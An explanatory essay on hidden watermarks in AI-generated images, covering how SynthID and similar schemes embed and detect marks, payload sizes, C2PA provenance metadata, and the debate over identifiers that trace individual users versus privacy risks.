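# Hidden watermarks in AI-generated images: provenance, tracking and rights control

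## How a hidden watermark works and what it can carry

A hidden watermark is a signal in an image's pixels that people cannot see but matching software can read. Companies that run AI image generators now routinely add these marks so that software can later identify where a picture came from. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, as Tarre reported in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026). That same month, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that pictures from ChatGPT would also carry Google's watermark.

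Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, traces the word "watermark" to thirteenth-century Italy, where the wire in a papermaker's mould left a thin line in the damp sheet. The line showed whose paper it was when the sheet was held to the light. Digital watermarks arrived in the early 1990s as a defence against copying. Hollywood studios put a different mark in each distributed copy of a film so that they can trace a leaked copy to whoever received it. A hidden mark in an AI image can likewise identify a company or a single recipient, and nobody can tell which by looking at the picture.

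### Labels, metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Four different things go by similar names. A visible label is a logo or caption that people can see without software, and anyone can crop it out. OpenAI says users of its image tools can get one by asking for it in the prompt. This label is not connected to the machine-readable signals in the same file.

Content Credentials are signed metadata stored in the image file alongside the pixels. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), sets the standard and calls each record a manifest. According to C2PA (2025), a manifest consists of assertions (statements such as "created" or "edited"), a claim that connects them to a signer, and a digital signature over the whole. Every manifest must include a list of actions and a hard binding, an assertion that ties the record to the file cryptographically, so that any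 change to the file invalidates it. A valid signature shows that a recognised signer issued the record and that nobody has tampered with it since, but C2PA does not guarantee that the record is true.

Metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and many platforms discard metadata on upload. A hidden watermark is in the pixels, so it is copied with them, even in a screenshot, but it holds very little data. A metadata manifest can list every edit with its time and tool, while the highest-capacity current watermarks hold about a thousand bits, roughly enough for one long sentence.

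A stored fingerprint leaves the image unchanged. Software computes a short numerical summary of the picture, the provider stores it in a database, and a later search compares the summary of a suspect copy with those on file. The picture contains no mark to remove, and a person who inspects the file cannot tell that a fingerprint exists. The weakness is false matches, which become more likely with each entry added to the database. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) estimates that a service with millions of entries needs a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons or lower.

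### One picture's path through SynthID-Image

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image is the best-documented watermark in mass use. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, an encoder that writes the mark and a decoder that reads it. A detector consists of a decoder and a rule for deciding from its output whether an image carries the mark.

After the image model generates an image $x$, the encoder takes $x$ and a string of bits $c$ and returns a new image $f(x,c)$ with slightly different pixel values. The string $c$ is the payload, the message that a watermark carries beyond its presence. The pattern of changes depends on the picture as well as the payload. DeepMind trained for this to make it harder to copy the watermark from one image to another. The company gives the user only the marked image and keeps the original private, since anyone who had both could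 subtract one from the other and study the difference.

Next the harbour goes out into the world. The user crops it, a friend takes a screenshot, a social network recompresses the file. Each step disturbs the pixels and with them the mark, so the training has to include such damage. Leaving the payload aside for a moment, DeepMind's formula for robust detection is

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon .$$

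$g$ is the decoder, $\tau$ is an edit drawn at random (such as a rotation, a filter or compression), and $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the pair when the decoder misses a mark after the edit, and the second penalises it when the decoder reports a mark on an unmarked image. The condition on the right limits the visible difference $d$ between the original and the marked copy to a small amount $\epsilon$. The average covers everyday edits, but an attacker would look for the worst edit, and Gowal and colleagues regard training against that as largely unsolved.

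In the last step, the decoder reads the copy without access to the original or the prompt. It returns one score for the presence of a mark and another for each payload bit, and the sign of each bit's score gives that bit's value. Because DeepMind separated detection from payload decoding, a badly damaged image can still be identified as marked when its payload is unrecoverable, and an operator who only wants to know whether a mark is present need not decode the payload.

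The operator sets the threshold score at which the detector reports an image as marked. This threshold determines the false positive rate, the share of unmarked images that the detector wrongly reports as marked. DeepMind ran its published comparison at a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a platform that scanned a billion unmarked photographs would flag a million of them.

DeepMind sets the detection threshold using measured scores instead of an assumed score distribution. It sets aside $n$ unmarked images and scores them. If $k$ of these score at least as high as a new image, the new image gets the value $p=(1+k)/(n+1)$. An operator who reports a watermark only when $p$ is at most 0.001 keeps the false positive rate to 0.1%, provided the set-aside images resemble those the detector will be used on. Since $p$ cannot be lower than $1/(n+1)$, guaranteeing a false positive rate of one in a million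 requires about a million set-aside images. A similar calculation with marked images lets the operator abstain when the evidence is weak both for and against a watermark.

### Marks added afterwards and marks built in

SynthID-Image is a post-hoc scheme, meaning that its encoder marks a finished picture, and it would work equally well on a photograph. Other schemes build the mark into generation. Stable Signature, for example, retrains the component of a diffusion model that turns the model's internal representation into pixels, so that every image generated by that copy of the model carries the same string of bits. Others put a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, and the detector must run the process backwards to find it.

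Specialists disagree about whether it is better to build a watermark into the generation process or add it afterwards. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, argue that a mark added afterwards is more vulnerable to rotation, cropping and other manipulation because it isn't part of the generation process. They also list SynthID as a built-in scheme, although DeepMind's own paper describes it as post-hoc. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind chose the post-hoc approach mainly for practical reasons. A single encoder works with every current and future Google model, and engineers can update it or switch it off without changing a generator. They accept that this approach reduces image quality somewhat, while built-in marks can avoid any loss, but warn that built-in marks may reduce the variety of images a model produces. DeepMind's own tests of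 SynthID make it hard to argue that post-hoc marks are fragile in general, although they compared it only with other post-hoc methods.

The choice also affects how easily a provider can single out users. A post-hoc encoder takes the payload as an input, so it can write a different number into every picture without extra work. A string trained into a model's weights identifies that copy of the model, so giving each user a separate string would require a separate copy for each user. Some built-in methods avoid this limit. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026), for example, describes a way to write user identifiers into the model's internal representation of each image without retraining.

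### How much fits in the payload

A "zero-bit" watermark carries no message, so a detector can only check whether the mark is present. A multi-bit watermark carries a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, so telling $N$ things apart takes $\log_2 N$ bits, rounded up.

| What the mark must tell apart | Bits | Available values |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made or not | 1 | 2 |
| A thousand model versions | 10 | 1,024 |
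| A billion accounts | 30 | 1.07 billion |
| 100 billion images, in numbered sequence | 37 | 137 billion |
| Any image from any provider, by a random number | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Using 128 bits instead of 37 lets different companies issue numbers without consulting each other. Sequential numbers need a central counter, but random numbers can be issued independently if they are long enough to make collisions unlikely. Among $n$ random numbers of $b$ bits, the expected number of identical pairs is about $n^2/2^{b+1}$. For 100 billion images and 64 bits, that is roughly 270 pairs. With 128 bits, it is far below one trillionth.

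Current systems have room for all of this. Watermark Anything, the method with the smallest payload in DeepMind's comparison, holds 32 bits, enough to give each of four billion accounts its own number. SynthID-O, the version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes Meta's Pixel Seal, which embeds 256 bits, and Kazempourradi and colleagues mention a research system, ChunkySeal, that embeds 1,024.

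The harder problem is recovering the whole identifier, since one wrong bit turns it into a different identifier. If a decoder reads each bit correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it recovers all 136 bits only about one time in four. Designers therefore use some of the bits for redundancy. Cao and colleagues call the information the provider wants to convey the "message". They call the longer string embedded in the picture the "codeword", which includes enough repetition or error correction to survive some damage. TrustMark, the watermark Adobe uses, has 100 raw bits. The sample identifier in Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* takes up 68 of them, and most of the rest are used for error correction.

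### Quality, robustness and payload

The more data a watermark carries, the harder it is to keep the mark invisible and make it survive editing. The problem becomes easy if the mark can be visible, since a bold pattern can be both durable and full of data. StegaStamp, an older method whose marks can survive printing and re-photographing, comes close to such a pattern. DeepMind collected 10,000 ratings for each method from people who looked for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures, and StegaStamp's marks produced the most visible flaws of any system in the study.

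A watermark that carries more bits is easier to damage, partly because each bit gets less of the image. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) examines designs in which each bit occupies one block of a grid over the image. On a 512-by-512 image, 64 bits would get blocks of 64 by 64 pixels, while 1,024 bits would get blocks of 16 by 16. A small blur or shift that leaves most of a large block intact can ruin a small one.

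*BiSLW* (2026) reports that going from 32 bits to 128 in one built-in method lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of closeness to the unmarked image, from 38.82 to 36.34 decibels. Under a combination of edits, the share of bits read correctly fell from 0.98 to 0.87, which at 128 bits leaves about 17 wrong. By contrast, the 32-bit and 128-bit versions of the latent sign-clamping method performed almost alike on 500 test images, with the longer payload spread over about 6% of the model's internal representation. So at these sizes, it seems a method can carry more bits with little loss in performance, at least against ordinary edits. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of 32 methods, similarly finds that newer systems carry more bits with no visible penalty and that robustness has become the main limit.

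Flat logos, pixel art and black-and-white images offer few places to hide a change, and DeepMind considers it reasonable not to watermark some of them, such as nearly uniform images.

### Three levels of identification

The same 136 bits can serve very different purposes, depending on the kind of number a provider encodes in them. DeepMind trained SynthID-Image without assuming what the payload means, so a provider could switch from encoding its company name to identifying its customers without changing either network.

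An origin-only mark shows that an image is AI-made, or identifies the company or model that made it, but carries no information about the user. If a million people use the same generator on the same day, their images all carry the same message. OpenAI says its provenance signals include no details about the user, organization or prompt, which is consistent with an origin-only mark.

A request identifier is a number unique to one act of generation. If the provider draws it at random, the number itself contains no information about anyone. Connecting it to a person requires a linking record, which is the provider's stored data tying the identifier to an account, device, prompt or network address. With that record, the provider, or a court that can compel the provider, can find the account behind a single picture in one query. If the provider never writes the record, or deletes it after a month,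 the number can't be traced to an account. Examining the image can't reveal whether a linking record exists, because the record would be in the provider's database.

A user identifier is a number assigned to one account and placed in every image that account makes. Attaching a name to it through the provider still takes a linking record, but because the number repeats, people can sometimes identify the user without one. Suppose a woman posts one AI picture under her own name and another from an anonymous political account. Anyone who can read the payloads will see the same number in both and can connect her to the anonymous account. Request identifiers do not allow this, since her two pictures would carry unrelated numbers.

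### Who can read the mark

Most watermarks depend on a secret. Cao and colleagues write that the method may be public, but a key usually determines where and how the signal is embedded, and only the parties that embed and verify the watermark know it. In a system like SynthID, the trained decoder also needs protection. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that people can upload a picture to the app and ask whether Google AI made it. Google runs the check itself, and PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that it has not released a decoder that people can run themselves.

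Keeping the decoder private is sound security, because an attacker with a copy can test tiny pixel changes in private until one defeats it. Gowal and colleagues consider removal particularly easy once a model is open. But without the decoder, users cannot read the payload in their own pictures and have to rely on the provider's description of it. Adobe made the opposite choice with TrustMark. Its decoder is available in Python, Rust and JavaScript, and anyone can extract the number from a marked file, although the information the number refers to is still on a server.

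### A watermark as a pointer to stored metadata

That server can be used to recover Content Credentials after a file has lost them. C2PA calls the technique a soft binding, in which a watermark or fingerprint links a copy of the picture to a manifest in an online repository. Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 53 methods on C2PA's list in September 2026, 44 of them watermarks and 9 fingerprints.

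C2PA illustrates how a watermark can recover a lost manifest with the example of a graphic designer who uses an AI tool to draw a famous monument in a flood. The tool attaches a manifest that records the use of AI, and she adds a watermark. Someone else takes a screenshot, which discards the manifest, and posts it as news. A reader's browser finds the watermark, fetches the manifest from the repository and flags the picture as AI-generated. In Adobe's version, software uses TrustMark to extract the number in the watermark and sends it to Adobe's server, which returns the identifier of the matching manifest. A further request retrieves the manifest. Because a forger could copy a watermark from one picture to another, C2PA suggests also storing a fingerprint in the manifest and checking that it matches the picture.

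With the pointer, a watermark of a few dozen bits can lead to a record of any length. The watermark must carry a number specific to the picture to retrieve that file's history, because millions of files share a mark that shows only origin. When the generator writes that number as it produces the image, the number is a request identifier. How much it exposes depends on what the provider puts in the manifest and what else it stores alongside it. C2PA's white paper gives the prompt as an example of what a manifest may record. The search can also reveal which image someone is checking. Adobe's sample command, for example, uploads the whole picture along with the watermark number to the company that answers the query.

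## The case for marking AI images

Companies that mark AI images want people to be able to tell where a picture came from after it leaves the service that made it. Many researchers want the mark to also lead to the account behind the image, so that investigators can find someone who makes a sexual picture of a classmate or a fake receipt. A mark that records only the origin is enough to identify the service, but tracing the account requires a user identifier, or a request identifier and a record linking it to the user.

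### Why the mark has to be in the pixels

OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials, a form of metadata, to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. It added Google's SynthID watermark two years later because metadata is too easily lost. Resizing an image, converting it to another format or sending it through a messaging app can remove the metadata, so people often lose it by accident. OpenAI keeps the metadata because it holds more detail, and relies on the watermark when the metadata is gone.

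Visible labels survive a screenshot but are easy to remove. OpenAI put a visible logo on videos from its Sora generator, and services that erase it soon appeared online, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, an archive of AI failures. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind consider visible marks ineffective because deep learning can now remove them.

The remaining option is software that guesses from a picture's appearance whether AI made it. Such a classifier learns from real and generated images and needs no cooperation from the company that made the picture. The same press report calls these tools unreliable, and Gowal and colleagues expect detection to get harder as image models improve. They add that even a classifier that was always right would often not show which company or model was responsible. A watermark detector has an easier task because it looks for a signal that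 engineers designed to be found. More realistic image models shouldn't make that task much harder, since SynthID's encoder marks the finished picture however realistic it is.

All this depends on the mark surviving edits. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in DeepMind's own tests, the partner version of SynthID was still detectable in 99.72% of marked images across worst-case edits, compared with 83.37% for the next best method.

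Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind expect decoders to run automatically on most content shared on the web, as social networks, search engines and companies that collect training data screen what passes through them. Someone scrolling through a feed would then see a label without having to suspect anything. Marking also helps AI companies, because models get worse when they train on AI output, and a company that can recognise AI images can keep them out of its training data, as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) note in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They add that many customers want pictures with no sign of AI, visible or invisible, which discourages companies from marking them.

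### Microsoft's proposal to combine watermarks with signed metadata

Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, produced a study dated January 2026 that supports watermarks but gives them a smaller role. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) compared signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and asked which results a website could safely show to the public. They listed 60 combinations of outcomes that attacks and errors could produce. In one, the manifest is missing, the watermark is readable and the fingerprint matches nothing.

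Only 20 of the 60 gave what Young and colleagues call high confidence. In all 20, either the signed manifest is still attached and passes every check, or the manifest is gone but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies attach signed metadata to each picture and add a watermark that can be used to recover the metadata. They want public checking sites to show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. They consider fingerprints useful for manual investigation, but too prone to false matches and too expensive at scale to use for public answers.

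One worry is an attack that makes a real photograph look fake. Suppose a photographer publishes an authentic picture of police beating a protester. An official who wants to discredit it opens the picture in an AI editing tool, changes a patch of sky and reposts it. The tool correctly adds its watermark. A site that reads only the watermark will then report that AI generated or modified the picture, which is true but badly misleading. A site that recovers the picture's manifest can show the original beside the edited copy and outline the patch of sky. Google's public detector can't make this distinction. According to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026), the detector's sample result shows only that Google AI made or edited the file.

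The high-confidence rule is awkward for pictures that a social network has recompressed. Recompression changes the data, so the hash should no longer match, even though the watermark may still be readable. Young and colleagues say that when a watermark is present but the hashes differ, a site should avoid showing the result to users who might trust it too much. But altered copies are a large part of the reason for putting a mark in the pixels. Google's and OpenAI's public tools report a watermark by itself, which seems more useful for a reader who wants to know whether a viral picture of a flood is AI-made. Microsoft's caution makes more sense where the dispute is about what somebody changed.

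Young and colleagues also warn against opening a detector to the public without extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, because an attacker can keep submitting altered copies until one passes. Google opened its detector in October 2026 with daily limits and, according to Rijo, a ban on bulk checking by software.

For the provenance purposes Google and OpenAI describe, a mark needs to record only the image's origin. Microsoft's design requires a separate number for each image. When the generator assigns that number, it in effect identifies the request that produced the image. Young and colleagues ask lawmakers to treat privacy as a critical part of provenance rules. They see value in recording identity when a person or organisation chooses to include it.

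### Marks that lead to a person

Cao and colleagues list accountability as an aim of watermarking, separate from protecting ownership and identifying the model behind an image. They give non-consensual explicit content as one of the abuses that generative AI has made easier. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for watermarks that identify individual users. It argues that ordinary detection shows that an image is AI-generated but not who generated it, which does little about a person who posts political deepfakes anonymously.

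A woman who finds an AI-generated sexual image of herself on an anonymous account already knows it is fake. The police could use an origin-only mark to identify the company whose system generated the image, but the company would have little to help it find one customer among millions unless it had kept the image, a fingerprint of it or a searchable log of prompts. If the image carried a user identifier, or a request identifier that the company's records linked to an account, the company could find and suspend the account, and the police could ask for the account's records.

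User identifiers could also help detect fraud. Someone who sends invented receipts to ten insurers from ten email addresses looks like ten customers, but the same identifier in all the images would connect the claims. Jiang and colleagues list banning repeat offenders among the expected benefits. Young and colleagues include fraud prevention among the uses of authentication technology within organisations, and suggest it might also deter some people from making harmful images if they expected consequences. Microsoft's internal analysis found that the likely benefits varied with the method and the type of harm, and that for some harms no method was likely to help much. Deterrence works only on people who know about the mark, so it doesn't justify keeping an identifier secret.

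Researchers call this user attribution. *SoK* (2024), an overview of watermarking for AI-generated content, distinguishes it from model attribution, which can use one fixed watermark for everything a model produces. In the version Jiang and colleagues describe, the provider gives each user a string of bits at registration and stores it in a database. The encoder writes that string into every picture the user makes. To trace a suspect picture, the decoder reads its string and the software finds the user whose string matches it in the most positions. If the match is above a set threshold, the software attributes the picture to that user.

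The match can tolerate a few misread bits. To increase that tolerance, Jiang and colleagues make each new user's string as different as they can from those already in use. They tested the scheme with three existing watermarks, on ordinary photographs and on images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E. They report nearly perfect attribution for unedited pictures even with 100 million users, and high accuracy after JPEG compression. A provider could also shorten the list of suspects by excluding customers it trusts, or by using network addresses and behaviour to identify likely abusers. An attacker who has the decoder can still defeat the watermarks tested.

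Abuse often starts with someone uploading a real photograph and asking an AI editor to change it. The result is harder to trace, because the editor redraws much of the picture and may destroy a watermark already in it. *TRACEMARK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several existing watermarks on 90 kinds of edit with 100 registered users. After one editor, a method called RoSteALS identified the right user 97.5% of the time. After another editor, which changed the pictures by about the same amount, the rate was 24.9%. For a rival method, VINE-R, the rate was 52.9% after the first editor and 92.2% after the second. Each method did better on the editor whose underlying model resembled its own, although the comparison doesn't prove that this was the cause.

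Wu and colleagues addressed this by training the watermark through the editor. Their encoder marks a photograph, the editor changes it, and a detector predicts which user asked for the change. Wrong predictions are used to adjust the encoder and the detector, but not the editor. The trained models picked the right user out of 500 in 87.5% of cases on average. That is impressive engineering, but an error rate of one in eight is far too high if the names are going to the police. The test conditions were also favourable, since the pictures came from the same pools used in training and each model handled only one editing instruction for one type of image. The software always names a registered user, even for a picture with no mark, so Wu and colleagues say a real service would need a rule for rejecting such images.

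Some people want their pictures to identify them. An illustrator whose AI-assisted work circulates without credit might want proof that it came from her account, and Jiang and colleagues mention false copyright claims on AI images as one of the problems motivating their work. A user identifier could help her somewhat, but Wu and colleagues stress that their mark identifies whoever requested the edit and doesn't establish ownership or authorship. The mark would look the same if she had uploaded another artist's drawing and asked for a new background. She also doesn't need a hidden identifier in everybody else's pictures, because she could add a mark herself or sign the file with Content Credentials in her own name.

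### How widely companies have adopted hidden marks

DeepMind announced SynthID on 29 August 2023 as a test for some business customers, according to PPC Land. On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a detector that anyone can use, and Google said it had marked more than 180 billion images and videos, as Constantin reports. All the totals below are Google's own.

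| Date | Total marked | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 10 billion pieces of content | PPC Land |
| October 2025 | More than 10 billion images and video frames | Gowal and colleagues |
| November 2025 | More than 20 billion pieces of content | Google |
| May 2026 | More than 100 billion images and videos | PPC Land |
| October 2026 | More than 180 billion images and videos | Constantin |

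Google changed what it was counting, so the early rows aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. The last two rows, which use the same unit, imply that Google marked more than half a billion images and videos a day between May and October 2026. Constantin reports just over a million requests a day to check images and videos across Search, the Gemini app and Chrome, or about one for every 570 newly marked items.

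OpenAI is the most important adopter of SynthID outside Google. Since May 2026, it has put the watermark in images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its interface for developers, and in July it extended the mark to audio. NVIDIA uses SynthID on output from its Cosmos models, which generate simulated scenes of the physical world. As of October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* listed OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao as partners whose media the detector recognises, with Apple to be added "soon".

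Fact-checkers had access to the detector before the public did. In May 2025, Google invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list for it (*SynthID Detector*), and the European Broadcasting Union includes the tool in its guide for people who verify news. Google often presents SynthID as a way to settle the origin of images that are already spreading. When Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, announced in May 2026 that Search and Chrome would check for the mark, he displayed a widely circulated AI-generated photo, according to The National (2026). An example Google chose for its own conference is weaker evidence than a dispute in which a newsroom or a court had to rely on the mark.

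### What independent audits found

Marking was patchy outside Google and its partners when researchers last counted. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that 19 (38%) had adequate machine-readable marking, counting metadata as a mark. Only 8% had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. They published in 2025, before the European Union's marking rules applied and before OpenAI adopted SynthID, so their figures may well be too low for late 2026.

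Social networks are another point of failure, because a mark helps an ordinary viewer only if the platform reads it and shows a label. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators.

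In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of Indicator's posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC, the standards body for news media, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models.

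This was two months before OpenAI adopted SynthID, so those platforms were probably reading OpenAI's metadata. The audits measured which labels appeared on screen, not whether any pixel watermark survived the upload. They suggest that better watermarks alone won't fix labelling. Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found no sign that the company was adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its own meta.ai site.

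AI Forensics, a group that investigates online platforms, examined other people's AI images that appeared in search results. TikTok had labelled around half of those found on its platform. Instagram had labelled three of the 13 found there (23%), but that sample is too small to show how often Instagram labels AI images.

Public detectors are also incomplete. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six and fooled all but one. According to Constantin, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Meta's checker missed cropped versions of Meta's own AI images.

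### Generators that leave no mark

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer. No company then adds a watermark to the images, and the user can switch off any marking that came with the software. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs include a watermarking tool with some of their open models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues often found no mark in images from services that others had built on the two companies' models. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026), which proposes a way to trace images without watermarks, acknowledges that watermarks are accurate but objects that they require access to the generator and changes to it. Nobody can force those changes onto copies that users have already downloaded.

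Supporters largely accept that marks can't identify every AI image. Google's detector page states "This is not a general AI detector", and its help text adds that a clean result doesn't rule out AI, as Rijo reports. Young and colleagues expect marks to help against hobbyists and other unsophisticated users, but they expect attackers with the resources of a state to defeat watermarks, metadata and fingerprints. Supporters reply that people make enormous numbers of images with popular services that add marks, and that knowing the origin of those images is useful even if others go undetected.

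The fewer AI images carry a mark, the less a detector's failure to find one shows that a picture is real. Suppose a newsroom receives 2,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are AI-made, and half of the AI pictures come from services that add a mark. Suppose also that the detector finds 95% of marks and wrongly flags one unmarked picture in a thousand. It will correctly flag 475 AI pictures and wrongly flag about one real photograph, so the newsroom can be almost certain that a flagged picture is AI-made. Of the roughly 1,524 pictures that are not flagged, about 525 are AI-made. The absence of a flag therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from one in two to about one in three. If 90% of the AI pictures carried a mark, that chance would fall to about one in eight.

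Even partial marking makes a positive result useful, and each additional company that joins makes a negative result a little more informative. But as adoption widens, Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more suspicious of pictures without provenance information. This could hurt people whose real photographs lack it, such as someone who films an atrocity on a phone that does not add credentials.

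The reply is much weaker as a defence of user identifiers. Someone who makes a joke picture has no reason to avoid a marked service, so the mark will still be there if a stranger later passes the picture off as news. But a man who wants to make sexual images of a colleague can choose his tool in advance, and he has more reason to choose an unmarked one if he knows the popular services can trace him. User identifiers would still catch people who act on impulse or don't know about the mark. Those people may account for a good share of the abuse, but the pictures of millions of customers who did nothing wrong would carry the same identifiers.

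## The case against covert identifiers

Many critics of hidden identifiers want companies to mark AI images. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, has spent more than thirty years helping people use video to show what happened to them, such as a violent police response to a protest. Those people need viewers to believe real footage, and a record of its origin can help. WITNESS deliberately joined C2PA's work early (*Human Rights In Standards*, 2025), and staff member Jacobo Castellanos co-chairs C2PA's task force on threats and harms (Tech Policy Press, *Jacobo Castellanos*). Castellanos and Santos (2026) consider it a problem that most content still carries no provenance information (*Do We Need a Right to Reality?*).

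WITNESS objects to some ways companies and governments may use the technology. Its *Trustworthy by Design* reports that at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Castellanos called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asked for a system that also protects the people who film.

The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, raised similar concerns in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), which is based on the specifications, developers' public discussions and interviews with people who had built C2PA into products. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, accepts that watermarks are often useful but opposes laws that require them before anyone has worked out the side effects. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, encountered the problem much earlier, when it decoded the hidden dots that colour printers add to paper.

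Critics of covert identifiers all worry that a system for tracing pictures will end up tracing people who don't know it exists.

### From a number to a name

Suppose a man uses an AI image service to draw his president as a clown and posts the picture anonymously. The service has hidden a request identifier in the pixels and stored a record linking that identifier to his account, his network address and the time. A prosecutor who doesn't know the man's name, his prompt or the day he made the picture can send it to the company with a court order. An employee then decodes the identifier, looks up the record and hands over the man's email address.

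A data breach could expose the person who made an image if the thief steals the records linking watermarks to users and can also read the watermark. Reading it is easy if the decoder is public, as TrustMark's is. If the company keeps the decoder private, the thief must also steal it or find an insider willing to run it. An employee with access to both the decoder and the records could identify an image's creator without outside help, for example to find out who made an unflattering picture of a friend.

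A covert identifier could let a company trace a picture to a user even after deleting its own copies of the prompt and the picture. A short number linked to an account takes almost no storage, so the company could keep it for years after the deletion. The identifier adds less harm while the company still has the prompt or the picture, because it could search those to find the user without a watermark.

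Some organisations would rather not be able to identify people. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show that she works for a news agency without giving her name. The agency doesn't want to be able to tell which of its photographers took the picture, because a government could then force it to identify her. A promise to resist such demands would protect her only until the agency lost in court. Paquin discusses ways to sign a file that range from a pseudonym to full anonymity, and cryptographers have other remedies.

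### Names attached by default

Signed metadata can identify a creator without a court order if the software has already put the creator's name in the file. WITNESS gives the example of a documentary filmmaker, quoted by Masnick in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. Her distributors require her to use software that adds Content Credentials. During installation she enters her name, email address and country, as she would for any program. The software then attaches her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off, but the option is in an advanced panel she has never opened.

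Months later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad. She exports it in the usual way, and the file includes her name, though nobody set out to expose her.

The software in the story uses a real extension to C2PA. Early versions of the standard let a manifest name people. C2PA removed this in January 2024, and a month later a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), held its first meeting and took over the work on identity. Kaye and Dixon explain that, in CAWG's system, a company called an identity claims aggregator can collect proof of who someone is from social networks or identity-checking firms. When that person makes a picture, the aggregator issues a credential tying the verified identity to that file. The specification accepts government documents such as driving licences,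 as well as social media accounts and digital wallets.

A hidden watermark that identifies the creator is useful to an illustrator who wants credit, but if it is left on by default, it also identifies people who never chose to use it. Any single default will suit some creators badly. Kaye and Dixon note that artists and media companies often want their names attached permanently, while other creators don't want anyone to identify them.

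### Profiles built from many pictures

Omitting a creator's name from an image's metadata may not keep them anonymous. A C2PA manifest can also record the camera's latitude, longitude and altitude, its make and lens, and the time of each edit. One design program lets artists add a cryptocurrency wallet address. Ordinary viewers usually see a short label, but Kaye and Dixon found that C2PA's design gives every system in the production chain access to all unredacted metadata.

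In an example from WITNESS that Techdirt quotes, a government collects the manifests of an activist photographer's published work from an online store. Each manifest contains a place and a time. A single location might reveal little, but together they show where she has been for months. The government can learn this without access to any private file.

A user identifier in a watermark can let others build a profile of a person, because it links all the images made with the same account. If a woman publishes political cartoons anonymously and uses the same account to make an advert with her phone number on it, someone who can read the watermarks could connect the cartoons to her. Giving each request its own identifier would stop outsiders from grouping her pictures, but the provider could still group them using its records of which account made each request.

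Companies could use such profiles to sell things. Kaye and Dixon quote a warning from C2PA that tools that follow its specification may still sell information to third parties. They also list advertising platforms among the systems that already work with C2PA data. An AI company that put user identifiers in its images and searched the web for them could learn which shops, dating sites and political forums its customers used. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind expect decoders to run automatically on most content shared online, so the necessary scanning may happen anyway. Nobody has shown that an AI company profiles customers this way. With an origin-only mark, a company could not build these profiles from the watermark alone.

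### Checking a picture leaves a record

People who check a picture can also expose themselves. Suppose a reader in an authoritarian country sees a photograph of a massacre and clicks a button to check whether it is real. Her browser contacts a server that holds the picture's provenance manifest, and the server can log her network address, her approximate location, the time and the picture she asked about. If many people check pictures through the same company, its logs become a record of who checked which pictures.

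WITNESS warns that creators can be tracked too. Software may contact an outside server to timestamp a file, check a certificate or deposit a manifest. Each contact can link a device to a picture before anyone publishes it. According to the passages in Techdirt, the C2PA specifications include no way to consent to logs of these contacts or opt out of them, and no duty to tell people about them. Masnick finds this odd in Europe, where the law requires websites to ask permission before tracking what someone reads.

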